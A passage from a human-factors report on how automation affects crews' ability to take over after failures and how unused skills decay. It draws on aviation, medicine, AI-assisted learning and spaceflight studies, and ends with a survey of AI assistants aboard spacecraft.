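More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and worsen performance when a person had to take over. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Correlations measure how consistently two things vary together, not the size of the effect, so a correlation of −0.34 could mean delays of two seconds or two minutes. Of the nine studies that tested a breakdown, five found worse performance with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found the reverse. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that more automation went with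 better awareness and a higher workload, both the opposite of the average result.

People seemed to perform much worse after a breakdown when the automation had been choosing what to do, rather than only helping them understand the situation. In the six studies that compared both kinds of automation, the average correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits the explanation from 1995, because people who leave the choice to automation no longer have to work out what the facts imply.

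But only two of those six studies measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same research group and used AutoCAMS, the simulated cabin air system in which students had overlooked missed alarms. The evidence for a sharp boundary is therefore unusually thin, though it is more relevant to spacecraft than most. It justifies testing a design on both sides of the boundary, but designers can't use it to predict how much worse a particular crew would perform after crossing it.

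Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the pattern applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that 14 of the 18 studies tested only students. Only one of the other four measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed operating crews as they carried out procedures with different degrees of automation in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews' situation awareness rose as the automation did more, but their workload and their performance after a failure showed none of the expected effects.

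Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the automation that helped crews with their procedures kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. Crews reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

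Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first objection is still hard to answer, because a crew using procedure software to deal with a stuck valve is not taking over from automation, as it would have to if the software stopped or was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that automation can help experts deal with broken equipment, but it provides little evidence about what they do when the automation itself breaks.

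But Jamieson and Skraaning are right about the students. A spacecraft crew will have years of training but will also be responsible for far more systems than a nuclear crew, so neither group of test subjects is a close match.

A newer experiment supports part of the lumberjack prediction. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to act. For the rest, it moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts but resolved about the same proportion of them.

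Designers need to compare how long a person is likely to take to assume control with how long the fault takes to cause harm. A twelve-second delay hardly matters when a carbon dioxide scrubber fails, because the crew has hours to respond, but during a lunar landing the crew may have only those twelve seconds.

### Takeover in simulated spacecraft

Astronauts already steer robotic arms. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (2014), Li, Wickens and colleagues had 36 people guide a simulated arm to its targets. Automation helped them choose camera views and control the arm's path, and the amount of help varied between conditions. In some runs, either the path control or the hazard-avoidance system failed.

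In a study by Li and colleagues, people performed better and found the work easier as the automation did more, but when it failed, the extra help led to much worse performance. Of the studies in the meta-analysis, this one showed the most consistent loss of awareness and the most consistent benefits in routine work. Li and colleagues preferred a middle stage of automation, which gave enough help in ordinary work and reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

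In 2013, Hainley and colleagues studied pilots in a simulated lunar landing who began on autopilot and then took over some or all of the controls. At the switch, the pilots' workload rose and their awareness of the vehicle's condition fell. Both changes were larger when the pilots had more to control by hand. The pilots did not have to find out what had gone wrong, so taking over in a real emergency should be harder.

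A Mars crew may also have to take over while short of sleep. In 2011 Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested people in AutoCAMS once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. Each participant had one of two automated assistants, which differed in how much they did to manage a fault.

While the assistant worked, it helped tired operators maintain their performance, and the more automated version helped more. The operators also checked it more carefully than they had when rested, but they had less attention left for their other tasks. When the assistant failed and they had to work alone, they were more likely to perform poorly, so their careful checking evidently had not prepared them to do the whole job.

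This is a dilemma for designers, because a tired crew benefits most from automation but is also poorly able to take over from it. The experiment tested one night without sleep, which is different from months of slightly too little. Its results are a fair warning for people on night duty, but they cannot predict how those people will perform in the second year of a mission.

### Can more reliable automation lead to more accidents?

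If people recover less often from failures of better automation, an improvement in reliability may not reduce accidents. Let *N* be the number of times the crew needs a function, *f* the chance that the automation fails each time, and *r* the chance that a person recovers from the failure. Then

expected unrecovered failures = *N* × *f* × (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical comparison, one system fails once in 1,000 events, and people recover from 80% of its failures. A second system fails half as often, but because it does more of the work, people recover from only 50% of its failures.

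| System | Calculation | Expected unrecovered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| More automated | 1,000 × 0.0005 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The more reliable system leads to 25% more unrecovered failures than the less reliable one. To match the less reliable system, its users would have to recover from 60% of failures, or it would have to fail only once in 2,500 events. An engineer who tested only the machine would still choose the more reliable system, because the test would measure the failure rate, *f*, but not the users' recovery rate, *r*.

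The sum leaves out the benefits of automation when nothing fails. Suppose that a person using the less automated system makes an irreparable mistake once in 10,000 events while the machine is working, and that the more automated system prevents these mistakes. The less automated system's total then rises by 0.1 to 0.30, which makes the more automated system safer. The evidence for these routine benefits is stronger than the evidence that more automation makes takeovers worse, so a designer who ignores the benefits will tend to automate too little.

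The formula also gives every unrecovered failure the same weight, whether it spoils an experiment or kills the crew. It treats *r* as fixed, but recovery depends on how much time the crew has, who is awake and whether the automation has failed before. One cause, such as a power fault, can also disable several functions at once, and a crew that would recover from any one of those failures may not manage all of them.

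Nobody has measured *r* for a crew months into a long flight, so for now the calculation is most useful for showing designers that they need that measurement.

### Preparing for the handover

One remedy is to let automation collect and analyse information but leave the decision to a person. The meta-analysis recommended this where takeovers are a serious concern. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives it some support from a simulated combat flight, in which a computer located and identified the target while the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation. This benefit occurred during normal operation, so it is only indirect evidence about takeovers.

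An astronaut who presses an "approve" button without comparing the options is as passive as one who watches the software act, so the button does not necessarily leave the decision with a person. She is more likely to stay prepared to take over if the screen shows her the readings and several possible responses, and she has to pick one. This takes crew time for each decision, and it does not work when an urgent fault occurs while everyone is asleep.

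Displays that show people what the automation is doing and why may also help. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center teaches that this transparency can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. The meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge warned that a display that is too easy to read might teach the operator less about the system, because people remember information better when they have to think about it.

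*Adaptive automation* changes the division of work while the system is running. A computer might take over some tasks when an astronaut is overloaded and hand them back when she has time. Bainbridge described a 1979 experiment in which the computer began making decisions once a person controlling by hand had one other task waiting. If an autopilot was in control, the computer began only once three tasks were waiting.

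Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. The studies took place in industrial settings, where people, unlike astronauts late in a long mission, had not been relying on the same system for a year.

The computer also has to detect when the division of work should change. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students to rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation on ten-point scales every three minutes. When a student rated her workload one point above her own average, she was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. When she rated her fatigue one point above average, she was 1.4 times less likely to do so. Students did slightly better when their trust was above their own average, perhaps because they had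 learned to predict what the automation would do.

A computer could use such reports to detect when a person is in no condition to take over. But the group's earlier study found that workload had no effect and that rising trust slowed people down. Because two similar groups of students produced such different results, designers can't yet rely on these measures to trigger a change.

Even a good trigger for reassigning work leaves a dilemma. Taking work away from a tired astronaut gives her some relief, but she may lose track of the system. Giving her work to keep her involved may overload her. Bainbridge also cited evidence that people were happy to let a computer assign tasks when they had little to do, but often overruled it when they were busy. A crew may therefore resist the computer when it is meant to help. At a minimum, the crew must always know which tasks the computer is doing, or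 two astronauts may each assume that the other is handling a problem.

A graded handover passes the work to a person in steps. During a docking, for example, software could keep the spacecraft pointing in the right direction while the pilot controls only its speed, until she is ready to take over the pointing too. This could help, because the burden on pilots in the lunar landing experiment grew with the number of things they had to control, but that is not direct evidence that handing them over one by one works better. In the air traffic experiment, people took over each missed conflict completely, and Griffiths and colleagues list gradual transitions among the topics researchers still need to test.

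Gradual handover is possible only if part of the automation still works and the crew can tell which part. The Air France copilots received manual control all at once, with less protection than usual. A system could instead briefly hold the last steady pitch and thrust and tell the pilots why. That might have given the copilots the seconds they needed, but it could be dangerous if those settings were wrong.

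The right response to a failure depends on how quickly it does harm. Bainbridge thought that a failure that does damage within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If people have slightly longer, they can gain time with a response they have practised until it is almost automatic. If the system can safely wait several minutes, they can work out what is happening before they act.

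Safing, which automatically puts a system into a safe state, can give a crew time to understand a fault, but that state may stay safe for only a limited time. In the Loop A failure, the automatic shutdown left equipment at risk of overheating. Designers should therefore choose safe states that last longer than a newly woken crew needs to understand the fault.

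## Do people lose the skills that machines exercise for them, and how fast on a long flight?

A crew with plenty of time to understand a fault still has to know how to fix it. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability that someone does not practise, whether or not automation is the reason. An astronaut who struggles to restart a cooling pump by hand may have forgotten how, or may never have learned because the software did it in every training session. She may also still know how, but need ten minutes and two false starts to remember.

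In a presentation on why accidents keep happening, NASA distinguishes between crews who failed to monitor or understand the situation, crews whose skills had faded, and crews who never properly acquired skills that carry over to new problems. The distinction matters because a skill an astronaut never learned needs more training before launch, a faded one needs refresher training during the flight, and one that is slow to come back may need only a short warm-up.

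To tell these apart, an experimenter needs scores from the end of training, the first attempt after the gap, and the next few attempts. A low first score that recovers within minutes means the skill was still there. Many studies have only one or two of these scores, so they can show that people perform badly but not why.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles on people who had learned something and then stopped practising it. They converted each result to an effect size:

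*d* = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) / standard deviation

If scores follow a normal curve, a *d* of −1 means that the average person has dropped to about the 16th percentile of scores just after training. The average over 178 results was −0.95, but it depended on the task and what the experimenters measured.

| Task or measure | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | −0.75 |
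| Cognitive tasks | −1.15 |
| Speed | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | −1.00 |
| Tested in the same conditions as in training | −0.94 |
| Tested in different conditions | −2.07 |

Accuracy fell about three times as much as speed, so an astronaut who returns to a task after months away may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. The last row is worrying for people who train on the ground and then perform the task weightless in a damaged ship, but it comes from only four results.

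Longer gaps generally went with larger losses, but the pattern was uneven. The average *d* was −1.52 for gaps of one to two weeks, −0.65 for one to three months and −1.03 for six months to a year. The smaller loss at one to three months presumably doesn't mean that people recovered their skills. Different studies tested different tasks, so these averages don't show how one person's skills decline over time. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of over a year.

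Arthur and colleagues put the loss after a year at −1.4 standard deviations. On a normal curve, this means that the average person does worse than about 92% of people did just after training. The paper instead describes the loss as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes it sound mild.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who don't practise lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if the measure is accuracy, and after 13 months if it is speed. Suppose that an astronaut last practises manual docking just before an eight-month flight to Mars. If she loses accuracy by the same proportion each month, she will arrive with

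2^(−8/6.5) ≈ 0.43

or 43% of what training added. If she loses it in a straight line, she will arrive with 38%. Astronauts practise critical tasks far more than most people in these studies, so they should keep more than that, but nobody knows how much more.

Skills from workplace training seem to hold up better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results and reports an average effect of only −0.38, with no clear linear relationship between how long skills go unused and how much is lost. The reviews all show that unused skills decline, but their estimates of the decline vary too much to set a single time limit for how long a crew's skills will last.

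In 2000 Jürgen Sauer, Robert Hockey and David Wastell reported an experiment that used a task close to a Mars crew's work. They had trained 25 people extensively on CAMS, the simulated cabin air system, and eight months later 17 of them took a second test without having practised in between. The researchers found no general decline, although they had expected one. However, when the faults were complex, people concentrated more on the main control task and gave less attention to everything else.

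This is encouraging, since eight months is about as long as the outward flight. But 17 people is a small sample, and those who came back may have been the ones who had enjoyed the task or done well at it. Giving up side tasks, even if harmless in a simulator, may also be dangerous on a ship, where one of those tasks might be checking whether a second system is failing.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

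Airline pilots offer a different kind of evidence, because they can go months without using some of their skills while working full time. For comparison, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer ran an experiment, before cockpits were highly automated, on people who stopped flying altogether. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their results, published in 1971, showed that people could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, which they had learned well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

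*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly using only basic instruments, without an autopilot or flight director (the display that shows a pilot how to move the controls). Only two said they still sometimes practised this.

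Most of the pilots could still fly by hand in the simulator. While arriving at an unfamiliar airport without the autopilot or flight director, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 48, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Their flying was less steady in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when speed errors became common in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

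Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all had tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

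The experimenters also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off. When every airspeed reading was wrong, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight did so at least four times. Most correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added thrust.

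If astronauts' skills fade the same way, a crew member who takes over a docking after months of watching software may still handle the controls well. She is more likely to have trouble noticing a wrong range reading or remembering the next step, which a test of how steadily she steers would not detect.

Casner and colleagues suspected that the weaker pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing. About every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots who reported more of these thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (correlation 0.76).

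With only 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also has two possible explanations. Pilots who think about other things while the computer navigates may gradually forget how to navigate, or they may remember perfectly well but make mistakes in the simulator because their minds wander there too. The same pilots had not been tested earlier, so we can't tell whether they had ever been better.

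### Does flying more often help?

Long-haul and short-haul pilots both rely heavily on automation, but short-haul pilots land far more often. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014). They chose almost all the pilots at random, because volunteers tend to be unusually good. The captains had more than four times as many flight hours as the first officers, but had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

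Each pilot returned to the controls 25 minutes before landing, after a simulated rest break. The autopilot then failed, and the pilot had to follow the airport's landing beam by hand. Seven of the 27 captains strayed beyond the limits for keeping their licences, compared with two of the 30 first officers. That difference could be due to chance. But the captains' typical error was also more than twice as large as the first officers', both sideways and vertically, and that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

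The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), partly addresses this problem by testing 126 captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted accuracy best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. This suggests that choosing a Mars crew with long flying careers is a poor substitute for practice during the flight.

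Unlike Casner's pilots, these pilots showed a loss in hand-flying itself. The two findings are compatible because Casner counted only large errors, which out-of-practice pilots rarely made, whereas the German researchers measured every deviation from an exact path. A small deviation that is harmless on one task may be dangerous on another, such as docking.

Pilots may also not notice that their skills have declined. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They rated their skills highly, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A crew should therefore not choose what to practise by asking astronauts which skills feel rusty.

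### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The airport's vertical guidance beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. Pulling the thrust back also put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer maintained the aircraft's speed. The crew did not realise this, and the speed dropped more than 30 knots below the target before they tried to climb away.

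Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as a failure of manual flying skill, while NASA lists it under lack of monitoring or understanding. The NTSB's findings support both views. The board criticised the crew's monitoring of airspeed and concluded that the captain would probably have noticed and corrected the falling speed if he had had more chances to fly the 777 by hand in training. The airline's policy was to use automation as fully as possible. The captain was still learning the aircraft, so the accident is better evidence about skills pilots never fully acquire than about skills that fade.

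In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert asking airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when their workload is low. In its 2022 guidance on flightpath management, the agency again asked airlines to keep pilots proficient in manual flight. Both times, it left airlines to decide how much practice is enough.

According to Casner and colleagues, older US rules on how recently a pilot must have flown come from the early research on forgetting. Under these rules, a pilot without passengers may fly in good visibility after almost two years without flying. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking.

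### Doctors who work with AI part of the time

Doctors have provided some of the first evidence on what happens to people's skills after they start using AI in their ordinary work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas live on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. After introducing it, the centres did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date.

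The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. If the whole drop was due to the doctors, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, they found no adenoma where they would have found one before. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

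This result differs from most of the aviation evidence because the doctors kept practising, doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI made them worse within three months, they may have become less thorough in searching because AI helped them search for much of the week. They probably still knew what an adenoma looks like.

But the study can't establish that AI was the cause. It was observational and compared different patients in different months, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Even with AI, the detection rate was about 25%, lower than before the system arrived, although such systems usually raise it. This suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors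 to work without AI throughout, then compare both groups' unaided detection rates at the end.

### Learning something new with AI

A Mars crew will have to learn some tasks during the flight, such as repairing a part that nobody expected to fail. An AI assistant could help them finish the repair without teaching them how to do it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested for this effect in 52 programmers, most of them with at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

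According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them completed both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it did not.

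Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
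| Asked questions at first, then left the work to it | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups were very small. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned rather than how much they later forgot.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants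 in total, help from AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

The average effect of AI on learning therefore depends on what people ask it to do. Designers could have a spacecraft's assistant explain a repair and let the astronaut attempt each step when there is time to learn, and give direct instructions when there isn't. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help a crew repeat the repair months later.

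### The collision with Mir

Long gaps between uses of a skill are normal in spaceflight. When NASA was planning its space station, Wickman (1989) expected that astronauts there would use their piloting skills only once every three to six months (*The Effects of Automation on Work in Space*). In 1997, a cosmonaut aboard Mir had to dock a cargo ship by hand after a similar gap.

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards Mir by remote control, using hand controllers and a television picture from the ship. Russia was testing whether crews could dock cargo ships this way without the usual, expensive automatic radar system. Tsibliyev had launched on 10 February, so any docking training on the ground was at least four and a half months old. His first attempt at a similar docking, in March, had failed because he lost the picture, and the cargo ship flew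 past the station.

Controllers suspected that the radar had interfered with the picture, so they left it off for the June attempt. Without it, Tsibliyev had no direct reading of the ship's distance or speed and had to judge both from the size of Mir on his screen, where the station was hard to see against the clouds below. His crewmates, Alexander Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows but could not find it in time to measure its distance with a handheld laser.

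Closing speed is hard to judge by eye because the image of a distant object grows slowly. When an object at distance *D* approaches at speed *v*, its image grows by a fraction of about *v*/*D* each second. At 3 metres a second, that is only 0.3% a second from a kilometre away and 3% a second from 100 metres. A pilot who waits until the growth is obvious may have too little room left to brake.

Tsibliyev braked too late. The ship hit a solar array and punctured the Spektr module, and air began to leak out. The crew cut or disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed the module off, which saved the rest of the station.

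The missing range and speed readings are a better explanation than the long gap in training, though the gap may have contributed. A pilot who had just trained in a simulator would have lacked those readings too. Practice could have helped Tsibliyev only if it had included docking with the same poor picture and no radar. Refresher training with perfect instruments might have made him more confident without preparing him for this approach.

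### Skills after landing

Weightlessness can also make people perform worse, which an experimenter could easily mistake for skill loss. Steven Moore and colleagues reported in 2019 on eight astronauts who had spent about six months on the International Space Station. On the day they returned, the astronauts operated simulated vehicles on a moving platform and took tests of coordination and thinking. Their ability to control a vehicle had declined sharply, and they were also less dexterous and worse at perceiving motion and doing two things at once.

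A comparison group of 12 people who had stayed on Earth took the tests after a similar gap, to allow for lack of practice. Another nine people took them after 30 hours with restricted sleep, and their performance held up. Forgetting and tiredness therefore explain little of the astronauts' decline. The astronauts' performance was back to normal four days after landing, which also suggests that the decline came from readjusting to gravity.

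More practice during the flight may not prevent this problem. A crew landing on Mars would be adapting to gravity just when it might have to take over the lander, with nobody waiting to help. Designers could reduce the risk by making the lander stay safe for several days after touchdown without precise manual work by the crew. But the crew can't wait to adapt before the descent, so tests of manual landing need pilots who have just experienced a change in gravity.

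### Is the gap or the machine to blame?

Automation usually reduces practice, so most studies can't separate skill loss caused by lack of practice from skill loss caused by having a machine do the work. Comparing studies helps somewhat, because they combine lack of practice and automation in different ways.

| Study | Practice before the test | Automation before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
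| Mengelkoch and colleagues | None for four months | None, because flying stopped | Handling survived; thinking declined |
| Sauer and colleagues | None for eight months | None, because the task stopped | No general decline |
| Casner and colleagues | Little or none for some skills | Heavy use | Handling mostly survived; navigation was weak |
| *Flying the Needles* | Much for short-haul, little for long-haul | Used by both groups | Long-haul pilots were less accurate |
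| Polish colonoscopy study | Continued | Used for about half of colonoscopies | Detection without AI fell |

In the 1971 experiment, cognitive skills faded when people simply stayed away from a task, so that kind of loss does not require automation. *Flying the Needles* compared two fleets that both used automation, so the difference between them is weaker evidence for its subtitle, "Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots", than for the idea that frequent landings protect a skill. Only the colonoscopy study hints that a machine can weaken the skills of people who keep practising, and its evidence of cause is poor.

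An experiment could separate the effect of losing practice from the effect of supervising automation. Everyone would train on the same task, then spend several months either doing it by hand, supervising software that does it, or having no contact with it. If the supervisors ended up no worse than the people who had no contact with the task, automation would be harmful only because it replaces practice, and regular practice should solve the problem. If they ended up worse, supervising would have taught them bad habits, which extra practice might not correct. They might also do better, because following the software closely is a kind of rehearsal.

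### How much practice is enough?

The landing study gives a rough idea of how much practice precise hand-eye tasks need. Nearly all of the short-haul pilots, who made about 17 landings a month, stayed within the licensing limits, while a quarter of the long-haul captains, who made three or four, did not. All of these pilots also had four simulator sessions a year. That was evidently too few for some of the captains, although their two most recent sessions had focused more on decisions than on manual flying.

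More training before launch can reduce the need for practice later. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an old experiment on a tracking task, in which people keep a moving marker on target. Rehearsing the whole task during the gap after training worked best for people with up to five days of training. After eight days, rehearsing parts of it worked better, and after ten days rehearsal made no difference. This favours very thorough early training for steering and similar skills, but Casner and colleagues think cognitive skills need regular practice however well people learned them at first.

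The half-life from the 2025 review gives a first estimate of how often to practise. If accuracy halves every 6.5 months and each session fully restores it, a person who wants to keep at least a fraction *R* of what training added must practise every

6.5 × log₂(1/*R*) months

An astronaut must practise about every two months to keep 80% of a skill, and about once a month to keep 90%. Suppose the crew might have to take over 20 tasks, and two astronauts each spend an hour on every task per session. Monthly practice then takes 40 hours of crew time. If each of four astronauts has about 140 working hours a month, that is 7% of the total. Practising every two months halves the share to 3.6%. Neither figure includes the time needed to prepare exercises and discuss mistakes, and the skill half-life behind these practice intervals comes from people with much less training than astronauts.

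Scheduled manual operation needs the least equipment, because the crew practises by doing the real job. It suits slow, reversible tasks, such as adjusting a healthy cooling loop. But the crew would practise only normal operation, since nobody should damage a working scrubber for training. If they do have to take over, they will probably be dealing with a fault.

The crew needs a simulator aboard to practise handling faults. It doesn't have to look like a cockpit, since Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills. But the exercises must vary. In Casner's study, pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Astronauts can also practise without equipment by talking or thinking through a procedure.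 Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier review in which such mental practice helped more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones.

For events with a known date, training just before use takes the least practice time. Crews on the International Space Station rehearse on onboard simulators before a cargo ship arrives. A Mars crew could do the same in the last weeks before a docking or landing, so there would be little reason to practise those tasks every month of the flight. The crew could also rehearse a repair that can safely wait a day. An emergency that needs action within ten minutes leaves no time for rehearsal, so the skills for handling it need regular practice most.

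Whichever method a crew uses, the first attempt's score is the one that matters for emergencies. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that people relearn while researchers are testing them, which can hide how much they had forgotten. An astronaut who fails to restart a simulated pump and then succeeds twice has done well in training, but on the real ship the first attempt would have failed.

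## What can AI do aboard a crewed spacecraft today?

How much practice a crew needs depends partly on how much of the work its software can do. Spacecraft already automate a great deal, but nearly all of that automation follows rules written by engineers. Learned models have been used for much smaller tasks. The table lists the main attempts to use AI alongside a crew, starting with those that have flown.

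| System | Most realistic setting so far | What it was allowed to do |
|---|---|---|
| CIMON | International Space Station, from 2018 | Show procedures, answer questions, take pictures |
| Language models on Spaceborne Computer-2 | International Space Station, from 2024 | Answer questions from technical documents |
| Wukong AI | China's Tiangong station, from 2025 | Answer questions and support spacewalk work |
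| Daphne-AT | Simulated missions on Earth | Diagnose faults and recommend procedures |
| Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant | Three medical scenarios on Earth | Suggest diagnoses and treatments |
| COSMIC | Simulated missions on Earth | Talk with the crew and guide them through exercises |
| NASA Ames triage prototype | Laboratory demonstration | Question the crew, send a robot to inspect, propose actions |

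### What flew Artemis II

Some accounts of the Artemis II flight around the Moon credit AI with running the spacecraft. *AI in Space Exploration*, an article about the mission by the software company ELEKS, describes AI as becoming "the main system that keeps a crewed spacecraft safe". AI Magazine's *The AI Steering Wheel Behind Artemis II* (2026) calls AI "a silent co-pilot".

NASA's own description of the Orion capsule supports neither claim. *Avionics and Software* describes more than 750,000 lines of flight software that operate the spacecraft's systems, including power, navigation and propulsion, but does not mention AI. The crew could take manual control at any time and tested the manual handling early in the flight.

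On Artemis II, four identical computer modules run the flight software, each with two processors that do the same calculation at the same time. If their results differ, perhaps because radiation has corrupted one of them, the module stops sending commands. It then resets, gets the ship's current state from the other modules and rejoins them within 22 seconds. If all four modules fail, a different kind of computer with independently developed software takes over. HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* describes the main system as strictly deterministic, with every calculation happening at a planned time.

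A deterministic computer doesn't rule out AI, because a trained network can give the same output every time it gets the same input. But anyone who claims that AI was in command has to say which model did which job, and NASA attributes the flying to ordinary software.

The confusion may come from AI that engineers use on the ground. Lockheed Martin (2021), which builds Orion, applied machine-learning software to data from the capsule's tests. In four hours, the software built a model of normal operation from nearly 150,000 sensors. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, says in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that Artemis uses generative AI to search documents, simulations and telemetry for its experts, and that people make the final decisions.

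### Assistants that have flown with crews

CIMON was a floating ball with a screen for a face, developed by Airbus and IBM for the German space agency. Alexander Gerst first tried it on the International Space Station in November 2018. It could turn towards him, show him the steps of an experiment and record video. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe assistants of this kind as mainly procedural tools or mobile displays of technical data. IBM's software processed Gerst's speech on computers on Earth, so the signal delay would have prevented CIMON from holding a conversation near Mars.

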